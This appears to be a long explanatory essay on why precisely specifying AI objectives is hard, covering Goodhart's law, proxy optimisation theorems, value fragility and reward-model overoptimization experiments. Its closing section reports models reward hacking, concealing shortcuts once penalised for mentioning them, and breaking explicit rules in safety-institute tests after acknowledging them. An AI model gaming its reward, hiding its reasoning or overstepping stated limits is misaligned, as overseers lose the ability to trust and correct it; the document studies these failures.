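Other repairs have similar gaps. If the owner forbids the AI to move more than 50 kilograms, it can stay under the limit by building other machines that flood the building. If the owner tells it to accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, flooding the building still qualifies, and the AI might choose it for an unrelated reason, such as the plan taking up less disk space. A penalty of 0.001 for each extra machine would work in the original case, because the AI has at most 0.001 left to gain. But the penalty would also give the AI a reason to look for help that doesn't count as a machine.

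Yudkowsky calls this problem edge instantiation. The outcome that scores highest tends to be a strange extreme, and if people rule it out, the next highest is usually another strange extreme. This is a hypothesis about most of the utility functions people might write. Yudkowsky supports it with a series of failed repairs, though these don't prove that every repair fails. The problem is easy to miss in testing, because an AI told to fill a cauldron will fill it and stop if it can only carry buckets and can't do anything more extreme.

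### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail when people optimise for it. Suppose a company judges its chatbot's answers by their length, because longer answers have usually been better.

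- Regressional: length and quality don't match perfectly, so the longest answers are partly better and partly just wordier. The company gets less quality than the length suggests.
- Extremal: longer answers were better among answers of up to 500 words. At 50,000 words, that pattern no longer holds.
- Causal: good answers tended to be long because they contained a lot of information. Padding makes an answer longer without adding any.
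- Adversarial: someone else has a stake in the measure. If the company pays writers by the word to produce example answers, they will pad them.

The extremal and causal examples are based on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which describes trained models writing very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example of the adversarial form is a story from colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

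Several of these failures can happen together. The solar system full of tiny smiley faces, for example, is both an extremal failure and a causal one.

Regressional failure is unavoidable unless the measure is perfect, but it is usually the mildest kind. Extremal failure matters more for a superintelligence because people may get no warning of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to estimating a value between known points, and extremal failure to extending a line beyond them. A wind gauge might read accurately in every ordinary wind but too low in winds stronger than it was built for, and someone who tested it on ordinary days would find nothing wrong.

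### When the score is value plus error

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Let $V$ be how good a plan really is, $X$ the error in measuring it, and $U = V + X$ the score the AI sees. Suppose that value and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected value of a plan with score $u$ as

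$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u,$$

where the variance, Var, measures how widely a quantity is spread. If value and error have equal variances, the expected value is half the score. A plan that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, and a plan that scores 20 is worth 10. Anyone who takes the scores literally will be disappointed, but the plan with the highest score is still the best choice.

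This works because extremes on a bell curve are very rare. Suppose value and error each have a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 1. A plan could score 6 with a value of 3 and an error of 3, or with a value of 0 and an error of 6. The first combination is about 8,000 times as likely as the second, so a very high score is good evidence of high value.

Errors can have heavy or light tails. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. Extreme values become rare much faster in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve.

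Suppose the AI uses a different measure, which is exactly right about 99% of plans and overrates the other 1%. For the overrated plans, the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$, for any $x$ of at least 1. The table compares this measure with the first one. In each row, the AI picks at random from the plans that score above the number in the left column.

| Score must exceed | Expected value with bell-curve errors | Expected value with rare, heavy-tailed errors |
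|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

Anyone who compared the two measures on ordinary plans would prefer the second. It gives better results until the AI demands a score somewhere above 3, and then it quickly becomes almost useless, because plans that deserve such a score are much rarer than mediocre plans whose score contains a huge error.

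*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of both results, assuming that value and error are independent. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of value, the expected value of the chosen plan returns to the average as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit.

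Companies often try to keep a chatbot from exploiting errors in its reward model by penalising it for departing far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chatbot behaves normally except that one answer in a million is nonsense that the reward model scores at ten million. This raises its average score by about 10 while hardly changing its behaviour, so the penalty is small.

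The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors. But Gao and colleagues had found that optimising hard for a reward model's score can first improve answers and then make them worse. Light-tailed errors that are independent of value could not cause this, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on value. In one of their examples, value again follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exactly right about plans worth less than −1 or more than 1, but its errors for plans in between follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. On average, it doesn't overrate plans of any given value, and its errors have light tails. Even so, once the required score is high enough, nearly every plan that reaches it is a mediocre plan that the measure greatly overrates.

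How harmful a return to the average would be depends on the options the AI is choosing from. A plan picked at random from a city's proposals for a new hospital would probably be tolerable. But hardly any of the ways a superintelligence could rearrange the planet would leave people alive, so picking one of those at random would very likely kill everyone.

The result can also be worse than average if plans with large errors tend to be bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising a measure too hard is useless for the real goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

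### Moral ideas that agree only on familiar cases

These calculations assume that each plan has a true value, which the AI measures with some error. In extreme cases, there may be no true moral value to measure. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) argues that moral ideas with the same implications for familiar cases can justify pursuing completely different futures.

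The essay's first example is that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Measures of happiness show a similar pattern. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. All three measures would presumably rank a rich man with a loving family above a prisoner in constant pain. Two people who learned the word "happy" from cases like that could agree about almost every comparison. They might discover that they mean different things only when asked whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

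Most moral systems likewise agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, a utilitarian system might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious one might have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones. The comparison with strength fails here, because the person with the strongest arms still has a good grip, while the universe of rats is an abomination by religious standards, not even a second-best outcome. Alexander compares the moral systems to train lines that share a track across San Francisco and then end on opposite sides of the Bay Area.

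Moorhouse and MacAskill made a similar point about different people, comparing them to walkers who set off in slightly different directions. Alexander applies it to one person, who may have been following several moral ideas at once without ever having to choose between them. This person finds each extreme repugnant because it violates something they care about. An AI could have a perfect record of their everyday judgements and still be unable to determine which extreme to pick, because the ideas all lead to the same judgements in everyday cases.

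Alexander notes that this is a problem only for people who think morality depends on what people mean by it. If there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, one of the lines may be right, though the AI would still need a way to find out which.

A reader commenting on the essay suggested giving the AI a set of utility functions that roughly agree about ordinary cases, and having it judge each plan by whichever function gives that plan the lowest score. This would rule out the rats and the cubes, since each scores terribly on at least one function. But it would protect only things that at least one function takes into account.

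### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's warning about the variables an objective leaves out into a mathematical model. In the model, the world has several attributes and people want more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The AI's objective rises with some attributes and leaves out the rest.

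"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute its objective ignores will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the AI could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that its objective does count. This would raise its score, so the state could not have been final.

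The paper's main example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but they put only the first two in its objective because the others are harder to measure. In a simulation, the total value of all four rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The designers would have ended up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes they had put in the objective.

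A second theorem relies on a condition called compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually cause a disaster of any given severity or worse, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. Each further gain in what the AI counts takes more from what it ignores, and beyond some point the loss outweighs the gain.

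The model assumes that reducing a good thing always frees resources for something else, which is often false today. A factory run only to make paperclips still benefits from keeping its workers healthy, because sick workers make fewer paperclips. A superintelligence with robots would not need the workers, so the assumption is more accurate for it than for an existing company or government.

### When a proxy makes things worse

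Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when a proxy does harm. Neth's example has two attributes, such as happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. Neither can fall below zero, true utility is $x + y$, and the limit on resources is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best feasible world divides the resources equally. This gives $2^x = 2^y = 10$, so $x$ and $y$ are each about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the AI's objective counts only happiness. The AI will reduce beauty to zero, which leaves $2^x = 19$. Happiness and the total are then both about 4.25.

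The table shows one route the AI could take from a world where happiness and beauty are both 3.

| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the AI has spare resources, so it increases happiness without reducing beauty. Then it has to give up beauty for more happiness. Each gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty, until the last quarter-point of happiness takes away two points of beauty.

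Someone who starts at (3, 3) therefore loses 1.75 by letting the AI finish. Someone who starts at (2, 2) has a total of only 4, so they gain 0.25, even though the AI destroys all the beauty in their world. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which of them the proxy will harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies only that the harm would be severe if beauty could fall far enough below zero. Neth argues that compactness is too weak in this respect.

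The compactness condition is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we compress the true utilities in the example to between 0 and 1, keeping their order. The best world stays the same and the AI still chooses the world with no beauty, but compactness no longer holds. This matters because some people limit utility for other reasons, such as to avoid chasing tiny chances of enormous value.

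Neth proposes two conditions instead. The first, Minimal Balance, is that every best feasible world contains more than the minimum of at least one thing the proxy ignores. Since the AI reduces all such things to the minimum, it can't reach a best world. Minimal Balance holds in the example wherever the person starts, because the best world has plenty of beauty. But the person at (2, 2) still gains, so the condition guarantees only that optimising the proxy falls short of the best outcome. In this example, the shortfall is 2.39.

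Actual Balance compares the outcome with the present instead. It requires that the proxy ignores something that is now above its minimum, and that every feasible world with the minimum amount of it is worse than the present one. When both conditions hold, optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Without beauty, no feasible world is worth more than about 4.25. The present is worth 6 at (3, 3) and 4 at (2, 2), so Actual Balance correctly holds at the first point but not at the second.

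Actual Balance requires very little of human values, only that people judge any world with, say, no freedom at all to be worse than this one, however good it is in other ways. People could make that judgement even if their preferences were too muddled to give a complete ranking of possible worlds, let alone a utility function. An AI whose objective ignored freedom would then eventually harm them. Someone who thinks enough happiness could make up for having no freedom would deny that the condition holds for freedom, though it might hold for something else the AI ignores.

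An objective that included everything people care about would avoid this failure, but Neth points out that it could still give those things the wrong weights. How exact the weights would have to be is a separate question.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The AI could keep everything outside its objective unchanged, so that any gain in its score would be a real gain. But people would have to tell it to preserve things that nobody had thought to list. Alternatively, people could keep revising the objective to include whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Neth objects that people would also have to measure how much each attribute matters at every stage, and that they use proxies because they can't measure this.

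Neth's less ambitious suggestion is to switch the AI off when things start getting worse. The owner at (3, 3) should stop it when true utility reaches 6.58. But until then everything has been going well, and happiness, the measure the owner can see, keeps rising to the end. To stop in time, the owner would have to notice the loss of beauty without being able to measure it, and the AI would have to let the owner switch it off. The theorems don't cover how long any of this takes, so a fast AI might finish before anyone notices a problem.

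## How exact a specification has to be

An objective that includes everything people care about could still be slightly wrong, and how much harm that would do depends on whether value is fragile. The claim that value is fragile comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which predicts that any future not shaped by goals reliably inherited from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

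### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the best experience it can have and replays that experience until the end of time. A second mind has all the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure the third kind is possible.

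A pure maximiser would try new things to find better options, but it would not get bored, and it would stop exploring once that no longer helped. If it had to order 1,000 lunches from the same menu, it would try a few dishes and then order the best one every day. People want variety even after they have found the best dish, and Yudkowsky thinks this is a quirk of how humans evolved.

The essay consists mostly of examples and refers readers to Yudkowsky's earlier posts for the argument. The examples are less persuasive to someone who thinks only pleasure matters, since that person might be content with the endless replay. Yudkowsky also doesn't think every omission would be fatal. One reader commented that he would be fairly willing to give up the taste for salt and sugar, which he considered an accident of history.

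Fragility is different from complexity. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that an AI would need a large amount of data in its preferences to do the right thing without consulting humans further. A phone number is simple but fragile, because dialling one wrong digit reaches a stranger. A photograph contains far more data, but nobody notices one wrong pixel. Human values could be like the photograph if most mistakes in a long description of them did little harm.

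### Slightly different values

Value fragility is the claim that if two agents' values still differ slightly after both have reflected, a future optimised intensely for one agent's values will usually be worth little according to the other's.

People sometimes confuse fragility with the claim that reflection leads slightly different people to different values. The two Annas, who heard the same arguments in different orders, illustrate the claim about reflection. The question about fragility is whether each Anna would find the other's ideal future nearly worthless.

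If reflection usually brings similar people to the same values, an AI could start with a fairly inaccurate picture of what people want, as long as it then reflected as they would. If reflection doesn't do this and value is also fragile, people should expect to find little value in anyone else's ideal future, because no two people have exactly the same psychology. This would apply even to a close friend's ideal future, which is hard to believe.

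Fragility can't hold for every pair of values. An AI that wants at least one paperclip could make it and leave everything else to people. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips. If an AI needs few resources to get what it wants, even a little concern for what people want might be enough to leave them a good future.

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay accepted that relentless optimisation for an imprecise aim would produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if one agent had an overwhelming advantage. Competition might keep any single AI from getting its way, but it is less clear how that would help people. They would gain nothing if rival AIs divided the universe and each filled its share with things people don't value, such as paperclips or staples.

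### One misjudged state

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how strict a test of an AI's values would have to be to rule out every disastrous AI. In their model, people and the AI each rate every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. As the AI grows more powerful, it becomes more likely to bring about the states it rates highest. Its ratings are catastrophic if this always drives the true value down to the lowest possible level.

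In their simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, and the test ensures that the AI's ratings match people's in all but a small share of those states. Their example is an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting | People's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
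| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Cross and colleagues prove that when people rate no state as perfect, any test that allows even one misjudged state can let through a catastrophic AI, because the AI may choose the state it misjudges. With two on/off switches, that one state is a quarter of the total. But 20 switches have more than a million possible states, so an AI could rate over 99.9999% of them correctly and still prefer the worst one.

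The result is milder if people rate some states as perfect. An AI that also gave even one of those states the maximum score of 1 would have no reason to prefer the crash. It would be certain to crash the trains only if it underrated every perfect state and overrated the crash. With fewer errors, it might still be indifferent between a perfect state and the crash.

In a continuous world, no such test is strict enough. Suppose the test ensures that the AI's ratings are within 0.01 of people's for all but a millionth of the states that testers might sample. A catastrophic AI can still pass if its ratings follow people's everywhere except in a thin spike, which rises to 1 at the worst state. A thousand random checks would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a spike that covers a millionth of the states, but a powerful optimiser would go straight to it. Checking the worst state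 itself would help little, because the spike could be at a nearby state that is almost as bad.

This is possible because the test limits how often the AI is wrong by more than the tolerance, but not how wrong it can be on those occasions. A limit on the size of every error would work much better. If the AI's ratings were never off by more than 0.05, it could overrate its favourite state and underrate the best state by at most 0.05 each. Its favourite could then be at most 0.1 worse than the best, however hard it optimised. At the junction, it would let both trains go straight. But testers can't establish such a limit by sampling, since it has to hold for every state, including those nobody has imagined.

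Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that catastrophic ratings exist, and have not shown how likely training is to produce them. They describe the spike as not particularly natural, and expect that with a strict test the most natural ratings would be well aligned with humanity. Calculating the risk would require a probability for each set of ratings that training might produce. Even if we assume that training favours simple ratings, we can make the probability of any given set almost as high or as low as we like by changing the programming language used to measure simplicity.

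### The right goods in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues also consider an AI that values everything people value but trades the goods off differently. Such an AI will end up on the efficient frontier, where the only way to get more of one good is to give up some of another. But any point on that frontier could be the one such an AI ranks highest, depending on how it trades off the goods, and some of those points may be terrible for people. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might still spend the whole budget on the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

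This shows what the wrong trade-offs could do in the worst case, but small errors may do much less. In Neth's example of an AI that trades beauty for happiness, the two should count equally. The table shows what the AI would choose if it gave happiness too much weight but still counted beauty.

| Weight on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
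| 60% | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 90% | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 95% or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At 60%, people lose less than 1% of the best possible total. Each further gain in happiness means giving up more beauty than the last, so the AI goes to the extreme only if its weights are badly wrong.

A mistake about how the goods combine can be much more harmful. Suppose people have 10 units to divide between happiness and freedom, and the value of the result is the two amounts multiplied together. Five of each is worth 25, while 10 of one and none of the other is worth nothing. An AI that adds the amounts instead, with 51% of the weight on happiness, will choose 10 units of happiness and no freedom. Near an even split, though, both rules imply that a little more of either good is an improvement and that the two matter about equally, so someone who checked the AI's judgements only there might not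 notice the mistake.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a minimum amount of information about people's values that an AI's objective must contain for the AI to avoid catastrophe. They consider an AI that judges its behaviour only by the outcome, using an objective that its designers fix before the AI learns about its environment.

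They define catastrophe by comparing an unskilled robot with a superintelligent one that has no information about what people want. A robot whose movements come from an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless and leaves people with roughly what they had before. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective will rearrange the world into something people would probably find worthless. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes. The threshold may be as high as the value of the harmless robot's outcome, so a "catastrophe" in this sense can be much less bad than the end of humanity.

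Their bound on the information $I$, measured in bits, is

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[t\log_2\frac{t}{b} + (1-t)\log_2\frac{1-t}{1-b}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth at most 1. The baseline, $b$, is the average value people get from an AI that maximises a random objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The attainability, $p$, is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. If this chance differs between outcomes, $p$ is the highest one.

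The part in brackets roughly reflects how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which increases as safe outcomes get rarer. The designers also don't know which outcomes the AI will be able to achieve, so they need to specify more than one safe outcome, and the bound divides by $p$ to account for this. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, they need to list about a million.

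Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI that maintains a company's software. Each outcome is a full record of future requests, data and test results. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which is more than any designer could supply.

But the bound is much lower with other numbers that sound fairly pessimistic. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. The part in brackets is then about 2.33 bits, and the minimum is 2.33 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel in plain text. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.33 million choices, which a large company could arrange.

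| Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 705 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |

The theorem gives only a minimum, so these figures don't show that a short novel would be enough. They show that the conclusion depends on a far smaller baseline or attainability. A baseline 100 times smaller little more than doubles the minimum. The part in brackets reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes nearly as much data as describing it completely.

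That could be true of arrangements of atoms, hardly any of which contain living people. But the baseline also depends on how much the value of the bad outcomes varies. If some ruined worlds are slightly better than others, so that the standard deviation is just 0.01, the baseline is at least 0.005. With a threshold of 0.5, the part in brackets is then at most about 2.8 bits.

The attainability can easily be tiny if an outcome is a complete record of events. If the record includes 40 coin tosses that the AI can't predict or control, its chance of producing that record is less than one in a trillion. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one future is good gives no information about another that differs by a single coin toss. Human values are not like that, because people rarely care how the coins land, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge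 this as a limitation.

They therefore prove a second version that sorts outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. They argue that this would help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If an AI can achieve either everything in a group or nothing in it, a group is no more attainable than a single outcome. At the other extreme, a group might contain a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and with the first row's baseline the minimum falls below 4 bits. The theorem holds in both cases, but the size of the bound depends on which is closer to reality.

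### Whether learned errors are so dangerous

Many sceptics doubt that a trained AI would make the mistakes in Yudkowsky's examples, which look like those of someone writing a definition by hand. A person describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but a system that learned from thousands of photographs would probably include them. Similarly, an AI that learned what people value from a large record of human life would probably notice that they get bored.

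One reply is that an AI's ideas can be close to people's on everyday examples and still differ where it optimises hardest. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier, they can get one that looks like noise. Nobody planted these errors, and ordinary photographs rarely reveal them. Sceptics expect richer data to remove many of them, especially if the AI can interact with the world and keep learning. Others answer that this helps little unless people can check that the errors are gone before they rely on the AI.

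Errors that come naturally can also do severe harm, without any strange spike. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an objective that treats a means as partly an end. An AI starts by waiting, which is worth 0. It then passes through a preparatory stage, which is worth −1 for each step it stays there, and can go on to collect a prize. After that it has to wait again.

Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. If the AI keeps going round, it earns nearly 10 per step. Now suppose people are pleased to see it reach the preparatory stage, so the objective gives it 50 per step there. Under this objective, going round earns about 10 per step, while staying in the preparatory stage forever earns 50. So the AI stays, and the true result is −1 per step, the worst possible.

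This mistake is easy to make with people's choices, because they often reflect what people expect to happen next. Van Roy cites a game-playing AI, trained on human comparisons, that climbed a ladder leading towards a key and then stayed at the top. But the same mistake can be harmless in other conditions. If the wait lasted only 10 steps, going round would earn more than 87 per step under the mistaken objective, so the AI would collect the prizes as intended.

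The necessary accuracy also depends on whether people can correct the AI later. People who seem to disagree about fragility may instead disagree about whether an AI will quickly take over the world or people will be able to keep modifying it. If AI gains influence slowly, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its errors faster than its influence grows. Companies, governments and individuals already have aims that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure keep them roughly in check. This precedent is less reassuring for an AI with more power than everyone else combined.

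### Good, but far from the best

Some sceptics go further and think that even if an AI's slightly wrong values became permanent, the result might be a wonderful world, just not the most wonderful one possible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that such a world could still lack most of the value the future might have had.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live wonderfully happy lives. Everyone is free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended and animals hardly suffer. But this society might own conscious digital beings and treat them as software. If it gave them full rights instead, including the vote, they might soon outnumber humans and move the world away from human values. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which would be a mistake. They argue that often no choice is safe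 on every reasonable moral view, and that the people living with a mistake might never notice it.

In their simple model, the value of the future is several factors multiplied together, as with happiness and freedom above. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the expected value of the future is about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth less than 0.07. Yudkowsky's universe without boredom would be an example if variety were one of the factors. The model illustrates how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise good future, but it assumes that the factors multiply.

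"Worth little" also needs a standard of comparison. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, the coin toss is better, despite its 50% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse the toss, which suggests that by their values the common-sense utopia already achieves most of what is possible.

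On other views it achieves almost nothing. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because humanity could reach some 20 billion galaxies. An upper limit on value doesn't necessarily make the target easier to hit. If good and bad things count separately, each with its own limit, adding more good things eventually makes hardly any difference, but a tiny proportion of bad things in a vast civilisation is still a large amount. In one model of this, using one part in $10^{22}$ of all resources for bad things is enough to lose half the possible value.

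A narrow target isn't always hard to hit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how often humanity would hit it without seriously aiming for the best. But their argument and the sceptics' hope can both be right. An AI that kept everyone happy and free within the solar system would satisfy someone who refuses the coin toss, but someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would say it had wasted nearly everything. These two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about how exact the specification had to be.

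## What trained AI systems show about specifying values

Researchers can test parts of these arguments on a small scale with existing AI systems. They can train a system hard on a learned proxy and measure what happens to the quality they actually want. They can also ask language models to judge outcomes and check how sensible and consistent the judgements are. These two kinds of evidence bear on different questions, because a model can judge outcomes well and still exploit errors in the score it is trained on.

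### Optimising for a learned reward

Repeatedly asking people to rate a chatbot's answers during training is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised for a proxy's score and tracked the large model's score.

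They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot itself changes to earn higher scores. With both methods the true score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the distance between the original behaviour and the optimised behaviour (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The curves that fitted best were

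$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in true score, $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors undo the benefit.

Under these formulas, true quality with best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The table shows the best-of-n curve with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

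| Answers to choose from | Distance | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one. Penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect as stopping early.

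Companies can also collect fresh judgements during training and build a new reward model from them. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the total distance is split equally between $k$ reward models, the reinforcement-learning formula becomes

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Taken literally, this means ten rounds of judgements would allow ten times the distance and ten times the gain before quality fell. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. It still supports the view that a specification can be less exact if people keep correcting it, as long as they can still judge the new behaviour.

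*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that adjust a chatbot directly to fit people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so the chatbots were not just exploiting a preference for long answers.

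It is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of human data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this amount but did not identify a law for its effect. Such a law would help researchers estimate how many human judgements a system needs before it can safely do a given amount of optimisation.

These experiments confirm that optimising a proxy can improve results at first and then make them worse, but they don't show how bad things would get with a superintelligence. The formulas predict unlimited losses as $d$ grows, but that extrapolates far beyond the data. Gao and colleagues say that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that could. The experiment also left out human misjudgment. People sometimes approve of what only looks right, as when a robot hand trained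 on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. This error couldn't arise in the experiment because a large reward model defined true quality, which made its scores correct by definition.

### Breaking rules that the model understands

In reward hacking, a system scores well on a training or task measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. Developers may penalise any sign of this behaviour to train it out of a model, but that can make the behaviour harder to see.

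Suppose a model's written reasoning often shows that it is taking a shortcut, and its developers penalise each mention. This training can remove the shortcuts, or it can remove only the mentions. If it removes only the mentions, the shortcuts continue and the developers lose a useful sign of them. This is an example of Goodhart's law affecting a measure meant to catch reward hacking.

Some models have hacked their rewards even when the description of what people wanted was clear, so reward hacking isn't always evidence that people can't describe what they want. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Nobody prompted the models to cheat in AISI's tests. An automated monitor read their reasoning and actions, and because it can miss cases, AISI treats its figures as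 lower bounds.

According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in hacking exercises and then took those actions anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Stating the rules more clearly would not have addressed the problem in either case, since the model already understood them.

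Other cases are harder to classify. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed records of earlier tests and found that some agents had solved tasks using information they were not meant to have and would not have had in the situation the test imitated. If the instructions did not rule this out, the designers failed to say what they wanted; otherwise, the agents ignored the instructions.

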